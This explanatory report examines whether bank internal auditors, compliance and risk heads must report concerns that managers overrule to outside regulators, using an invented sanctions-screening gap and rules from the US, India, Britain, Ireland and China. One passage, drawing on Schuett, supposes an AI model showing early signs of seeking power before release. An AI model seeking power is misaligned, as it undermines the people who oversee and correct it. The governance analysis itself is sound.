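# Duties of internal safety staff to report overruled concerns to outside regulators

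## What does it mean to escalate a concern that managers have overruled?

Some employees are employed to check other people's work. In a bank they are internal auditors, compliance officers and risk officers; at a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), safety researchers do a similar job. These control staff can find a defect and propose a fix, but they can rarely order one. If senior managers reject the fix, delay it or weaken it, they have overruled the concern. Escalation means taking the concern to a higher level, first inside the firm and then, under some rules, to a public regulator. A few rules require a particular employee to report to the regulator, but most leave that decision to the firm or to the employee's own judgement.

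In this invented case, a bank handles 200,000 payments a day. The law forbids it to deal with people and companies on sanctions lists, so software compares the names on each payment with those lists and holds any match for a human to examine. Internal audit, the team that tests the bank's controls independently of its managers and reports to the board, finds that 3% of payments, or 6,000 a day, never reach the software because they arrive in an older message format. The head of internal audit asks for a fix within 60 days. The head of the payments business refuses. He says that the work would take engineers off a product launch, that the bank will replace the whole system in a year, and that nobody has found a sanctioned name among the unscreened payments. He signs a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to tolerate a known risk instead of fixing it.

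About 360,000 payments will have gone through unscreened if the fix comes on day 60, and about 2.2 million if it comes after a year. Nearly all of them will be ordinary payments, and the business head may well get through the year without a breach. His best argument is that nobody has found a sanctioned name among the skipped payments, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the bank has not screened them.

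He could also have overruled the concern less openly, by agreeing to the fix and letting the deadline pass, or by agreeing to screen only payments above $10,000. The first case is covered by auditors' professional standard on risk acceptance, which the Illinois State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Lesson 13* reprints for trainees. Under that standard, a head of audit may treat insufficient progress on an agreed plan as a sign that managers have accepted the risk.

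### Who can overrule whom

Most large banks divide risk management according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, issued the current version in 2020 and updated it in September 2024. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that most listed companies have adopted the model and that it is especially popular in finance.

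The business is the first line. It sells the products, runs the payments and is responsible for the risks that come with them. Risk officers and the compliance function (the team that checks whether the firm follows laws, regulations and its own rules) form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the business. Internal audit is the third line and examines the work of the other two. The lines are roles rather than departments, and one person can hold business and risk roles at once.

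The business owns the risk, so its head can accept it, but only within the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk the board is willing to bear. The dispute over the screening software is therefore partly about that limit. If the board tolerates no gaps in sanctions controls, the business head had no authority to sign the acceptance. If it has said only that such risks should be "low", both sides can argue that the board supports them.

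Compliance officers can object to the risk acceptance, but they work inside the management hierarchy. The IIA treats their role as part of management and never fully independent of it, even where they have a direct line to the board, as the law requires at some financial firms. A chief executive can therefore overrule the head of compliance much as he can overrule the head of payments. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, add that the direct line is often mainly a formality. Risk staff deal with senior managers every day and with the board only occasionally, and over time they may come to see things as the risk-takers do. They also tend to be less well paid and less experienced than the people they challenge. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel kept unauthorised positions for more than a year before the bank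 uncovered them in 2008. Control departments inquired several times into irregularities in his trades, but he gave false answers and no department challenged them firmly enough.

Internal audit is outside that hierarchy. The board hires and fires its head, and she can meet the directors without managers present. To stay independent, auditors take no management decisions, because they could not judge their own decisions objectively. The head of audit in the screening case therefore has no power to order the fix. The business head can decline to act on her finding, but he cannot make her withdraw it. Only the chief executive and the board can reverse his decision.

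### Up the ladder

The auditor who ran the test starts with her line manager, who in a small team is the head of internal audit. The head of audit then goes back to the business head. The standard on risk acceptance recommends that the head of audit explain the concern, hear his reasons and try to agree a new plan with him before anyone takes the matter to his superiors. Many disputes presumably end here, for example with an agreement to fix the problem in 90 days instead of 60.

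If this one does not, and she concludes that the risk exceeds the bank's appetite, the standard obliges her to raise it with senior management, here the chief executive. He can overrule the business head immediately, but he may also have some power over her. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing*, a policy statement that four US banking agencies revised in 2003, describes the ideal as a head of audit who answers only to the board's audit committee, on pay and budget as well as on findings. The agencies acknowledge that at many banks the committee receives the findings while an executive handles pay and budget. They worry that an auditor whose salary depends on the finance chief may go easier on the finance department. For banks that split the reporting this way, they prefer the chief executive as the administrative boss, but this helps less when she has to confront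 the chief executive himself.

The next step is the audit committee, a small group of directors, ideally all from outside management, who oversee the accounts and internal audit. The US agencies expect significant matters to reach the committee or the full board promptly, and the committee to judge whether managers are fixing weaknesses fast enough. The committee should also run a confidential and anonymous channel through which any employee can raise concerns about accounting, accounting controls or auditing. The junior auditor could use this channel herself if the head of audit drops the matter, though it is debatable whether a gap in sanctions screening falls within its scope.

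The full board is the last step inside the bank. It can order the fix, endorse the managers' decision to accept the risk, or choose a compromise, such as manual checks on the skipped payments until the new system arrives. Under the professional standard, the board makes the decision and the head of audit is not responsible for resolving the risk herself. By then she should have a file recording who knew what, in case a sanctioned payment turns up later. It should include a description of the risk, her reasons for concern, the managers' reasons for not acting, the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date of the discussion.

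After the board, the concern can go to the supervisor, the public authority that continuously oversees the bank and can inspect it, order changes and impose penalties. The supervisor may find the gap without anyone reporting it. US examiners expect full and timely access to audit reports and working papers, and they check whether the bank has responded promptly to significant weaknesses. But a large bank produces many reports, and an examiner has to ask for the right one. Whether the head of audit must volunteer the report depends on professional and supervisory rules that vary by country; the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defer to the law on this.

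Staff at an AI developer may have fewer places to take an overruled concern. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. From public information available in 2023 and 2024, Schuett concluded that the leading developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board committee for risk. An engineer in such a company could still write to a director, but would have no colleague whose job is to carry the concern upward and whose position does not depend on the research lead's superiors. Schuett proposes that internal audit should take on this role and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

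### Duty, permission, protection and reward

Suppose the board backs the business head, and the head of audit still believes the board is wrong. Four kinds of legal rule might affect what she does next. They affect her in quite different ways, though people often call them all "whistleblowing law".

| Legal device | If she stays silent | If she tells the supervisor and the bank dismisses her |
|---|---|---|
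| Duty to report | She breaks the rule and may face a penalty | The duty alone gives her no remedy |
| Permission to report | Nothing happens to her | The bank cannot hold the disclosure itself against her in court, but the dismissal may stand |
| Protection from retaliation | Nothing happens to her | She can seek her job back, or compensation |
| Reward | She gives up a possible payment | She may still collect, if her information leads to a successful case |

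Statutes often combine several of these, but the table shows what each would do alone. Only the duty makes it an offence not to report. The others make reporting safer or more attractive but leave it optional.

Permission to report outside the company matters because audit reports are confidential, and an employer may sue an internal auditor who gives one to an outsider. Arndorfer and Minto therefore argue for a safe harbour, a rule that protects internal auditors from litigation when they disclose confidential information in good faith. They note that external auditors, the outside accountants who examine a company's books, already have such protection, and they expect internal auditors to hold back without it. A safe harbour would allow an auditor to speak, but it would not by itself stop her bank from passing her over for promotion.

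The European Union protects whistleblowers through a directive, while the United States has long offered them substantial sums of money as well as protection (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*). Rodrigues (2022) describes the choice between reward and protection as one between carrots and shields. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, divide the field into rewards, liabilities, duties and protections, and use experimental surveys to compare them. The table above lists liability as the penalty that backs a duty, but liability deserves separate attention because lawmakers can create a duty without a penalty, and a head of audit might reasonably treat such a duty as advice.

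A safety employee who has a duty to report but no protection from retaliation risks a penalty if she stays silent and her job if she speaks. If she is protected but has no duty to report, her colleagues know that she had a choice, and the business head can treat her report as a personal attack.

### The firm's duty and the person's duty

The law can place a duty to report on the bank or on a specific person within it, usually whoever holds a particular post, such as head of internal audit or chief compliance officer.

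A rule might require the bank to tell its supervisor about any serious failure in its sanctions controls. Someone must still decide whether a 3% gap is serious. That decision is likely to fall to senior managers and their lawyers, and in the screening case the senior managers have already decided that the gap can wait a year. They have also told the board that the risk is tolerable, so they would find it awkward to tell the supervisor that it is serious. A duty on the bank therefore works well for defects that managers admit to, but it leaves the reporting of an overruled concern to the people who overruled it.

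If the duty to report falls on the head of audit, managers no longer make the decision. She must judge for herself whether the gap meets the test for reporting, and an instruction from the chief executive does not excuse her. If she fails to report, the penalty falls on her as well as on the bank's shareholders. The duty can also help her, because she can truthfully tell the chief executive that she has no choice.

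Personal duties require the firm to be clear about who does what. A recent change in EU banking law moves towards such clarity. The European Banking Authority consulted on draft guidelines under which each board member, senior manager and holder of a key function would have a written statement of their role (EBA, 2025). This document would not create a duty to report, but it would make it harder for three executives each to say that sanctions screening was someone else's job.

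### The case for a personal duty and the case against

One argument for a personal duty to report is that the head of audit has the test results, while the supervisor sees only what the bank shows it and what its examiners think to ask for. The board is not much better placed than the supervisor, because its outside directors work part-time and, as Schuett stresses, rely on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. Another argument is that managers have an incentive to accept too much risk. The business head gets his product launch this year, but the consequences of a missed sanctions match would come later, perhaps after he has changed jobs, and would fall partly on people outside the bank. A risk acceptance lets him take that risk on their behalf, whereas a duty to report would bring in an authority whose job is to represent them.

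Opponents reply that companies have boards to settle such disputes. The directors are responsible for the whole bank and can weigh the screening gap against other repairs that need the same engineers, while an auditor sees one defect at a time. If she must go to the outside supervisor whenever she is overruled, the board's decision is no longer final, and the supervisor gradually takes over running the bank.

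She may also be mistaken. The skipped 3% might be transfers between the bank's own accounts, with no outside party to screen. Managers who expect every disagreement to reach the supervisor may withhold information from their auditors, and auditors who fear a penalty for not reporting may report trivia. Arndorfer and Minto, who favour closer contact between auditors and supervisors, warn that badly designed disclosure requirements can worsen behaviour and weaken the controls they were meant to strengthen.

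The objection about boards is strongest against a duty that lets staff bypass the directors, and weaker against one that begins only after the directors have heard the concern and failed to act within a set time.

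## Must a bank's internal auditors tell the supervisor when managers refuse a fix?

Internal auditors generally do not have to tell the supervisor. Under their professional standard, the guidance of the US banking agencies and the directions that India's central bank issued in July 2026, the head of audit takes an overruled concern as far as the board or its audit committee and has no duty to go further. A few statutes, however, require the holder of a named post to report to a regulator. Supervisors rely mainly on their right to read audit reports, check which findings remain open and question the auditors. They may therefore learn of a refused fix without anyone reporting it, though perhaps a year late.

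### Where the duty ends

Before 2024, the professional standard used a looser test for when the head of audit should escalate a risk that managers had accepted. The IIA's *Standard 2600*, in the wording that took effect in January 2017, applied when the head of audit concluded that the risk "may be unacceptable to the organization". The IIA's 2024 standards keep the same route, through senior management to the board, but apply when the risk exceeds the organisation's risk appetite. Grant Thornton (2024), an accounting and consulting firm, advises heads of audit to agree with the board on how to document and communicate any decision to accept risk beyond that appetite.

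Under the old wording, the head of audit in the screening case could hardly have been wrong to raise the gap in sanctions controls, since such a gap plainly "may be unacceptable". Now she has to show that it exceeds a limit, which is difficult if the board has asked only for "low" risk. But a limit set by the board protects her from the charge that she is imposing her own view of acceptable risk. An agreed procedure also makes her report routine, and so easier to send than an accusation. Under both versions, her duty ends once the board knows.

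US supervisors build on this standard. In their 2003 statement, the four US agencies say significant matters should go to senior management and to the board or its audit committee. In *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement* (2013), the Federal Reserve added guidance for institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, drawing on what its staff had seen during the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve strongly encourages auditors to follow the IIA's standards and describes in some detail how they should challenge managers, but does not ask them to bring unresolved disputes to it.

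The 2013 guidance does strengthen the auditor's position inside the bank by allowing her to recommend restricting business in the affected area until effective controls are in place. In the screening case, she could recommend that the bank stop accepting payments in the older message format until the software can read them. The business head would then have to weigh his engineers' time against losing 3% of his payments, which would make the fix harder to refuse than when he signed the risk acceptance. The Federal Reserve also expects auditors to judge whether the bank's risk limits are reasonable, as well as whether managers stay within them. She can therefore tell the directors that "low" is too vague to be a limit, though they may disagree.

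In the 2003 statement, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise banks that hire an outside firm for audit work to keep the firm's findings from directors and senior managers only if both the firm and the bank's own audit manager agree. They also warn against using the accountants' idea of materiality to choose what the board hears, because any breach of a law may matter, however small the sum. Having both decide is a useful safeguard against a timid audit manager, but it too operates only inside the bank.

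India's rules are newer and, on this point, slightly weaker. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, replaced its instructions on internal audit on 31 July 2026. Under the RBI's *Internal Audit Function Directions* (2026), auditors should promptly bring significant issues that threaten the bank's business to the board, its audit committee "or senior management, as appropriate". The US agencies used "and" instead of "or". Read literally, the Indian wording would let a head of audit report only to the chief executive, even if the chief executive refused the fix.

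The RBI partly makes up for this elsewhere in the same directions. A head of audit may report to the audit committee, the chief executive or another executive director. If she reports to an executive, the committee must meet her at least once a quarter without senior managers present, and the committee and the board make the final decision on her performance appraisal. She therefore has a regular opportunity to tell the directors about the refusal, although the wording does not clearly require her to do so.

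The head of audit's risk ratings may give her more leverage than her right to report. The RBI has banks grade each activity on its inherent risk and the weakness of its controls. Where both are high, the area is "extremely high risk", and the bank must test every transaction in it and keep it under top management's continuing watch. If she could justify that grade for payments in the older format, leaving the gap open would commit the bank to that extra work. The business head would presumably contest the grade, and the board approves the method for setting it.

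India has a parallel set of rules, issued on the same day, for breaches of law and regulation. Under the RBI's *Compliance Function Directions* (2026), senior management, with the compliance function's help, must promptly report any material compliance failure to the board or its audit committee. As with a duty on the bank, those managers may have refused the fix themselves. The chief compliance officer has a separate duty to report major observations about compliance risk, but can meet it by telling the board, the audit committee or the chief executive. The officer and compliance staff also have a right to bypass their normal reporting lines and go to the board.

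The same directions do contain one duty to report outside the bank. If another regulator, such as the securities or insurance authority, expresses "any discomfort" to the bank, the compliance function must tell the RBI. The directions contain no equivalent duty for discomfort expressed by the bank's own auditors. The RBI evidently did not object in principle to making control staff report bad news, and it could have included overruled findings by adding a few words.

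At a branch of a foreign bank, an auditor's concern may go to head office abroad before it reaches any supervisor. The US agencies expect auditors to report significant adverse findings about a foreign bank's US operations to the head office's senior management and to its board or audit committee. In India, the head of audit at a foreign bank's branch reports to the audit function at head office. The directors at head office may consider the branch a small part of their business, while the local supervisor, which has the most reason to care about the problem, has to discover it for itself.

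### How the supervisor finds out

US examiners have a right of access to both a bank's internal auditors and their files, so an examiner can ask the head of audit directly which of her findings managers have refused to fix. She did not have to volunteer the answer, but once he asks, she must either tell him, withhold it or mislead him. If the bank is slow to provide access to the auditors or their files, the examiners may have to widen their examination, and the bank may face further supervisory action. Neither US statement requires managers to stay out of the examiner's conversation with the head of audit. The agencies prescribe private meetings only between the head of audit and the audit committee.

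Examiners also have a trail to follow, because the Federal Reserve expects large banks to track each finding until it is closed:

1. The auditors and the responsible manager agree on a date for the fix.
2. The auditors monitor progress and report to the audit committee on the age of open findings and on any that are overdue. For higher-risk findings, they also report the likely impact, the cause and the state of the fix.
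3. When the manager reports that the work is done, the auditors check it before closing the finding. For higher-risk findings they run substantive tests, over a long enough period to see whether the fix lasts.

This works best against a manager who agrees to a fix and then lets the deadline pass. He cannot close the finding by declaring the fix finished. Each month he delays, the finding looks worse on the overdue list, where an examiner will notice it even without reading anything else.

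A manager who openly refuses a fix may be harder to spot than one who misses a deadline. Once the business head has signed a risk acceptance, the fix may no longer have a deadline, and the finding can drop off the overdue list. The Federal Reserve's list of the minimum information an audit committee should receive includes budgeted and actual audit hours, but not the risks that managers have accepted. The committee should still see the status of high-risk findings, but it might not see a finding that the auditors graded lower, perhaps because managers persuaded them to. If the bank follows Grant Thornton's advice and agrees on a procedure for accepting risks that exceed its risk appetite, the examiner can ask for that document too.

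A weakened fix is probably the hardest to detect. If the business head agrees to screen only payments above $10,000 and does so, the auditors can confirm that he did what he agreed to and close the finding as complete. An examiner would have to compare the working papers with the final report to see that the auditors first asked for a stronger fix. The working papers should record any issue that the auditors waived and left out of the report.

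How far examiners look depends partly on what they think of the auditors. They judge the internal audit function as a whole to be effective or ineffective, and tell its head their conclusion. They rely on its work only if they judge it effective. They may then reduce or drop their own tests in areas the auditors have recently covered, although in high-risk areas they consider whether to do extra work. This is a sensible use of scarce examiners, but it means that at a well-audited bank the supervisor may know about sanctions screening mainly through the auditors' file. If nobody opens the file, the supervisor may have no test of its own that would reveal the skipped payments.

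Reviews may also come too late. Examiners should review the main elements of the audit function at least once a year, and the Federal Reserve expects auditors to cover high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months. The business head in the screening case asked for one year, so both the examiners' yearly review and the next audit could fall after the new system has arrived. Examiners also monitor audit functions between reviews and may well catch the gap sooner. But if an examiner finds the risk acceptance after six months, it will be too late for about 1.1 million payments.

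Once examiners know of a serious weakness, they can escalate it themselves. If they have doubts about the internal audit function, they speak first to its head and then, if their doubts remain, to senior management and the board or audit committee. If they find material weaknesses in the bank's controls, they discuss with colleagues at their agency how to make the bank correct them, and the options include formal enforcement. Their view of internal audit also affects the ratings they give the bank and its management.

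The board of a supervised bank does not have the final word now. An examiner who reads the file can reopen the directors' decision, and his agency can require the bank to correct the weakness. This weakens the objection that a duty to report would deprive the board of the final word. A duty on the head of audit would change who starts that process and how soon. The difference in timing is substantial for a gap that lets through 6,000 payments a day, but it may hardly matter for a slow-moving defect, such as an out-of-date manual, where the case for relying on examiners is much stronger.

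Access to the file is also less useful if the auditor has censored herself. A head of audit who expects trouble may describe the gap as a "matter for improvement", or accept the business head's assurance that the skipped payments are harmless. US supervisors try to prevent this by examining her independence. If she reports to an executive other than the chief executive on administrative matters, the committee should record its reasons and check at least once a year that the arrangement has not influenced her. These checks can show an examiner that she is badly placed to speak freely, but not what she would otherwise have written.

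Board records can help a supervisor a little. Under the RBI's *Governance Directions* (2025), as issued that November, India's public sector banks must keep a detailed record of board proceedings that includes individual directors' observations and dissents, and each director must confirm it. A supervisor who reads the record can see if a director sided with the head of audit and was overruled, but this helps only when a director dissents. The RBI has since amended its governance rules with effect from 1 October 2026. Business Standard's *RBI governance rules put bank boards, independent directors in focus* (2026) describes the changes as sharpening the focus on independent directors and accountability.

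### Moving the decision instead of the report

India may soon adopt a different mechanism, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. In June 2026 the RBI published draft rules for risk, compliance and audit functions. It gave the public until 9 July to respond, according to the press release reproduced in TaxGuru's *RBI invites comments on Harmonisation and Consolidation of Instructions* (2026). The RBI's draft *Governance Second Amendment Directions* (2026) would take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover, among other things, what happens when a manager wants to take a risk against the advice of the chief risk officer, the executive who heads the risk function.

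Suppose a regional head may approve loans of up to $10 million and wants to lend $8 million to a property developer. The chief risk officer advises against the loan and gives her reasons, as the draft requires. If the regional head adds adequate safeguards, such as more collateral, he can still approve it. Otherwise, the decision passes to the next person up in the bank's scheme of delegated powers. The bank must also report the case to the board or its risk committee.

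Under the draft, the chief risk officer's disagreement alone moves the decision away from the person with the most to gain from the loan, and the directors learn of it automatically, so she does not have to decide whether the matter is worth contesting. The draft would also make her an adviser with no vote. Under the 2025 rules for public sector banks, a chief risk officer who is one of the decision makers on a credit committee has a vote and shares liability for the outcome. She would probably still be better off overall under the draft, since colleagues can outvote one member of a committee without telling anyone above them.

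The rule has gaps. The draft does not say who judges whether the added safeguards are adequate, and if the regional head can do so, he can still make most decisions himself. The next person up may have the same sales targets. The rule also exempts risks taken by the board, because the bank has no higher authority. It does not require overruled advice to be sent to the RBI, which would learn about it as a US examiner would, by reading the bank's records.

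The rule also seems unlikely to help with the sanctions gap. The draft gives lending and investment as examples of taking risk, whereas the business head is refusing to fix a control. That is arguably taking a risk too, but the rule depends on the chief risk officer's advice. Because the finding came from internal audit, the head of audit would first have to persuade the chief risk officer to object. A version written for overruled concerns would need to cover audit findings and refusals to fix problems, which does not seem difficult to draft.

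The RBI also watches for the removal of control staff. A bank that wants to ignore its head of audit may eventually replace her, and a supervisor who hears of this can ask why. Existing rules cover the three heads of control functions unevenly, and the draft would fill the largest gap in those rules.

| Head of | Rules in force in 2026 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The bank reports an early transfer or removal to the RBI | The bank reports any appointment, early removal or exit within five working days, with reasons |
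| Compliance | The bank tells the RBI before an appointment or early removal, with a detailed rationale for any change | The bank gives at least five working days' notice of an appointment or early exit; the most systemically important banks also need approval to appoint |
| Internal audit | The internal audit directions require no notice | The bank gives at least five working days' notice of an appointment or early exit |

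Advance notice is better than a report afterwards, because the supervisor can question the bank while the officer is still in her job. The draft goes further for new heads of compliance and audit, whom the bank may not tell of their appointment until five working days have passed without an objection from the RBI. For removals, the bank would only have to give notice, and the draft does not require the RBI to hear from the person leaving. Notice of departures also does nothing for a head of audit who is overruled and stays in her job, which is surely the more common outcome.

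The compliance chief has a more promising route to the supervisor. The RBI's current directions require that he have the freedom and authority to deal with regulators directly. He must also take part in the quarterly informal discussions between the bank and the RBI or, if none takes place, meet the senior RBI official responsible for the bank once a quarter to discuss compliance issues. The directions for the head of audit give her authority to communicate with any member of staff but do not mention supervisors. However, internal audit should keep the compliance chief informed of audit findings that concern compliance, which include a gap in sanctions screening.

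In an Indian bank, the finding could reach the supervisor within about three months, after some 540,000 payments had gone unscreened. The officer who would pass it on may report to the chief executive, although the board or audit committee reviews his appraisal and only the board can approve his early removal. The RBI requires him to attend the meeting but not to mention that managers have refused the fix.

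## Which rules make a named person inside a financial firm report to the regulator?

Britain, Ireland and China require the holders of certain posts in financial firms to report some problems to the regulator themselves. British law on money laundering also makes it a crime for one such officer not to report. The British and Irish duties apply once the post-holder has the information, whatever her managers have decided. China's rule for securities firms is closer to a duty to report an overruled concern, because the head of compliance must go to the regulator if the company fails to report a violation. China's newer rule for banks and insurers lets the head of compliance do this but does not require it. None of these duties begins simply because managers have refused to fix a problem.

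### Britain's rule for senior managers

Britain's two main financial regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Since March 2016, senior managers have had four conduct rules of their own. The fourth, in the FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016), requires them to "disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice". At a large bank, the heads of internal audit, risk and compliance are among those with this duty. Rule 4 also covers more people than the other three, because the FCA's *COCON 1* (2024) exempts one group of senior staff from those three but not from Rule 4.

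Senior managers have to volunteer information to the regulator, while ordinary staff have to be open when it asks them something. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* (2016) says this is because senior managers see more that might matter to a regulator and have the expertise to recognise it. A British head of audit therefore cannot wait for an examiner's question, though her American counterpart can. If reporting to the regulator is part of her job, she must do it "promptly", but the guidance gives no number of days.

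When several senior managers learn of the same defect, the guidance sets out when one may leave the report to another. Each has a statement of responsibilities recording what she is in charge of. A manager who learns of something the regulators could reasonably expect to be told must first decide whether it falls within her own statement. If it does, she should make sure the regulator is told. If not, she may assume the responsible colleague is dealing with it, unless she has reason to think otherwise. If she is unsure whether the colleague is dealing with it, or whose area it is, the FCA expects her to ask.

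In the screening case, sanctions controls probably belong to the payments head or the head of compliance. The head of audit could start by assuming that one of them will tell the FCA, but she knows the payments head thinks the gap can wait a year. That gives her reason to doubt the assumption, so she should ask. She can reasonably stop there if the head of compliance says he has already reported the gap, but she can no longer rely on him if he says the bank has decided not to report it. The guidance does not specify what she should do next about a matter outside her own area, but Rule 4 has no exception for such matters, and she would be taking a considerable risk by staying silent.

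She does not have to show that anyone refused the fix. The regulators might expect to hear about a large gap even if the bank is already repairing it, and might have no interest in a trivial one even if the bank has decided to leave it. If she decides the gap is not worth reporting, the FCA will consider whether she reached that view after reasonable enquiry and analysis, so she would be wise to write down her reasons.

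The payments head also has duties if he is a senior manager. Under the guidance, he should carry out an independent review's reasonable recommendations in good time unless he has good reasons not to. He may weigh the costs against the benefits. He must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank gives the FCA the notifications it owes. His acceptance of the risk may settle the matter inside the bank, but it does not entitle him to keep the gap from the regulator. He also cannot avoid disclosure by sending the matter to the lawyers. Guidance dated April 2026 protects legally privileged communications but still requires managers to report the matter discussed in them.

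One passage of the guidance does make disagreement with superiors a trigger for reporting. It concerns British branches of foreign firms, whose strategy often comes from head office. When head office proposes a significant change, the responsible senior manager in Britain should assess its effect on the branch and try to carry it out within the rules. If she thinks the plan is likely to break the rules and the firm proposes to go ahead, she should promptly inform the regulator. The passage is about strategies, so it would not easily cover a refusal to repair software, but extending it from foreign firms' plans to any firm's refusal to fix a serious defect would take little redrafting.

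Rule 4 sets no penalty of its own. A manager who breaks it faces the regulators' general powers to discipline individuals, which include fines.

### Why Britain left other staff out

The junior auditor who found the unscreened payments has no duty under Rule 4. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined British banking after a series of scandals, recommended that contracts and staff handbooks refer to a "duty" to blow the whistle inside the firm. The FCA and PRA considered this in their February 2015 consultation paper, *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers*, but did not propose making firms write the duty into employment contracts or putting it in their own rules for individuals.

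Their first worry was that employees might expect the regulator to punish them for keeping quiet and their employer to punish them for speaking up. They also feared that anxious staff would protect themselves by making reports of little value, which would overwhelm the services meant to handle them. Firms, trade unions and trade bodies had raised similar concerns in informal discussions.

The FCA confirmed the decision that October in a policy statement with the same title, *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015). Of the 40 respondents who answered the question, 36 agreed that staff should have no regulatory duty to speak up. Several argued that a duty could encourage openness and spare people the dilemma of whether to report. Of the 50 responses to the whole consultation, 36 came from regulated firms or from trade and professional bodies, so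 the result probably reflects the views of employers more than those of the people who would have had the duty. One respondent observed that staff often have a contractual obligation to speak up about breaches of company policy, which suggests that employers do not object to such duties in principle.

The FCA chose to make reporting easier rather than impose a duty to report. It required larger deposit-takers and insurers to set up internal channels for any kind of concern, have a non-executive director oversee them, and tell their British staff about the regulators' own whistleblowing services. The FCA wanted employees to know that they could go to a regulator at any stage, even without raising the concern internally first.

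The regulators' reasons against a duty to report are weaker when the duty covers only a few senior people. A head of audit can feel trapped between her employer and the regulator just as a junior auditor can, but she knew this was part of the job when she took it. There are also too few heads of audit to flood anyone with reports. However, the duty doesn't cover a junior auditor whose boss drops her finding. She is allowed to go to the FCA, but if she decides not to risk her career, the regulator may never hear from the person who knows most about the problem.

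### Ireland's duty on holders of approved posts

In Ireland, section 38(2) of the *Central Bank (Supervision and Enforcement) Act 2013* places the duty to report on anyone in a "pre-approval controlled function", a post that a firm may fill only with the written approval of the Central Bank of Ireland. These posts include directors and the heads of compliance, risk and internal audit. In *Protected Disclosures including Whistleblowing and Infringement Reports*, the central bank gives 1 August 2013 as the date the Act took effect and offers people in these posts a separate disclosure form.

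The list of posts can grow without a new Act, and anyone who takes a listed post also takes on the duty to report. *Central Bank updates list of Pre-Approval Controlled Functions ("PCFs")* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Dillon Eustace, records the addition of a head of anti-money-laundering. Kelleher (2026) reports in *Updated Central Bank PCF List with Head of Safeguarding Roles Included* that two more posts joined on 10 February 2026: the heads of safeguarding at payment and electronic money institutions, and at crypto firms. The Governor of the central bank signed the regulations that created these two posts.

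The duty covers information about a possible offence or other breach of financial services law, or about someone deliberately hiding or destroying evidence of one. The post-holder must disclose it as soon as practicable if she believes it will be of "material assistance" to the central bank. This duty is narrower than the British rule, since a practice can be dangerous without breaking any law. In the screening case, she would need to know whether the bank's failure to screen payments might itself breach financial services law, or whether a breach occurs only when a sanctioned payment goes through.

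The duty to disclose under section 38 does not depend on what managers have decided. Suppose the head of audit finds a clear breach on Monday and the business head agrees on Friday to repair it within 60 days. The head of audit must still disclose the breach if she thinks the information would help the central bank. Under the professional standard she would go to the chief executive and the board first, but the Act does not require her to wait for them. She could perhaps argue that reporting was not practicable until she had checked her facts, but it would be harder to argue that she had to wait for the next board meeting.

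The head of audit need not report if she has a reasonable excuse. The Irish Act gives two examples but allows others. The first is that somebody else has already disclosed the information. A British manager may sometimes assume that a colleague is reporting, but the Irish excuse applies only if the colleague has done so. The second is that the disclosure might tend to incriminate her. The payments head, who overruled her and chose to leave the gap open, might well rely on this excuse if he holds an approved post. The head of audit only found the gap, so she probably could not use it and may still have to report.

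In return she gets unusually strong protection. The Act as passed, in the Irish Statute Book (2013), makes it an offence for an employer to penalise an employee for such a disclosure, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of up to €250,000, or both. Penalising includes dismissal, demotion, unfair treatment and the loss of a chance of promotion. She is not liable in damages for the disclosure unless she knew it was false or misleading. She can also sue anyone who harms her because of it, but she cannot claim twice for the same matter.

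She has to give her name, because Part 5 of the Act does not protect anonymous disclosures. The Central Bank of Ireland says it will not tell a firm that anyone has made a disclosure, but it may reveal her identity where an effective investigation requires it. In the screening case, her own bank could probably guess who had reported, because only a handful of people knew enough to do so.

The penalty for failing to disclose is much less clear than the penalty for retaliation. Section 38 sets no fine or prison term for failing to disclose. An amendment reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, adds this failure and knowingly false disclosure to a list of grounds. The list appears to belong to the Central Bank Reform Act 2010, the law under which these posts are approved. If so, a post-holder who stays silent mainly risks her standing as a fit person for the post. For a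 head of audit in a small financial centre, losing that standing may be a greater threat than a fine.

### China's two answers

China has separate regulators for securities firms and for banks and insurers, and they disagree about whether a head of compliance must report over the company's head. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) made it compulsory in its measures on compliance at securities firms and fund managers, *证券公司和证券投资基金管理公司合规管理办法* (2017), which it revised in 2020. When the head of compliance finds a violation or a hidden compliance risk, the measures require her to act in this order:

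1. She promptly tells the board and the chief executive, proposes what to do, and presses the company to put the problem right.
2. At the same time, she presses the company to report promptly to the CSRC's local office.
3. If the company does not report in time, she must report to the local office directly.

The last step applies only if the company has not reported the problem in time, whether or not managers have agreed to fix it. A company could report the problem, refuse to fix it and still comply with this part of the measures. This trigger seems sensible, because once the CSRC knows about the problem it can decide whether the refusal is acceptable. The weakness is that the measures don't say how many days "in time" allows. A chief executive can say for weeks that the report is nearly ready, and the head of compliance has to judge when waiting has become a breach of her own duty.

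A separate procedure applies when the company rejects compliance advice. The head of compliance gives a written opinion on internal rules, major decisions and plans for new products. If the company does not accept her opinion, it must put the matter to the board, which decides. Nobody has to report the disagreement itself to the CSRC. But if the board backs the managers and the plan creates a violation or a hidden risk, she returns to the first step of the list.

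These measures do not require an internal auditor to report outside the firm. All staff and business units must promptly report violations and hidden risks to the head of compliance, so an audit finding should reach the regulator through her, if at all.

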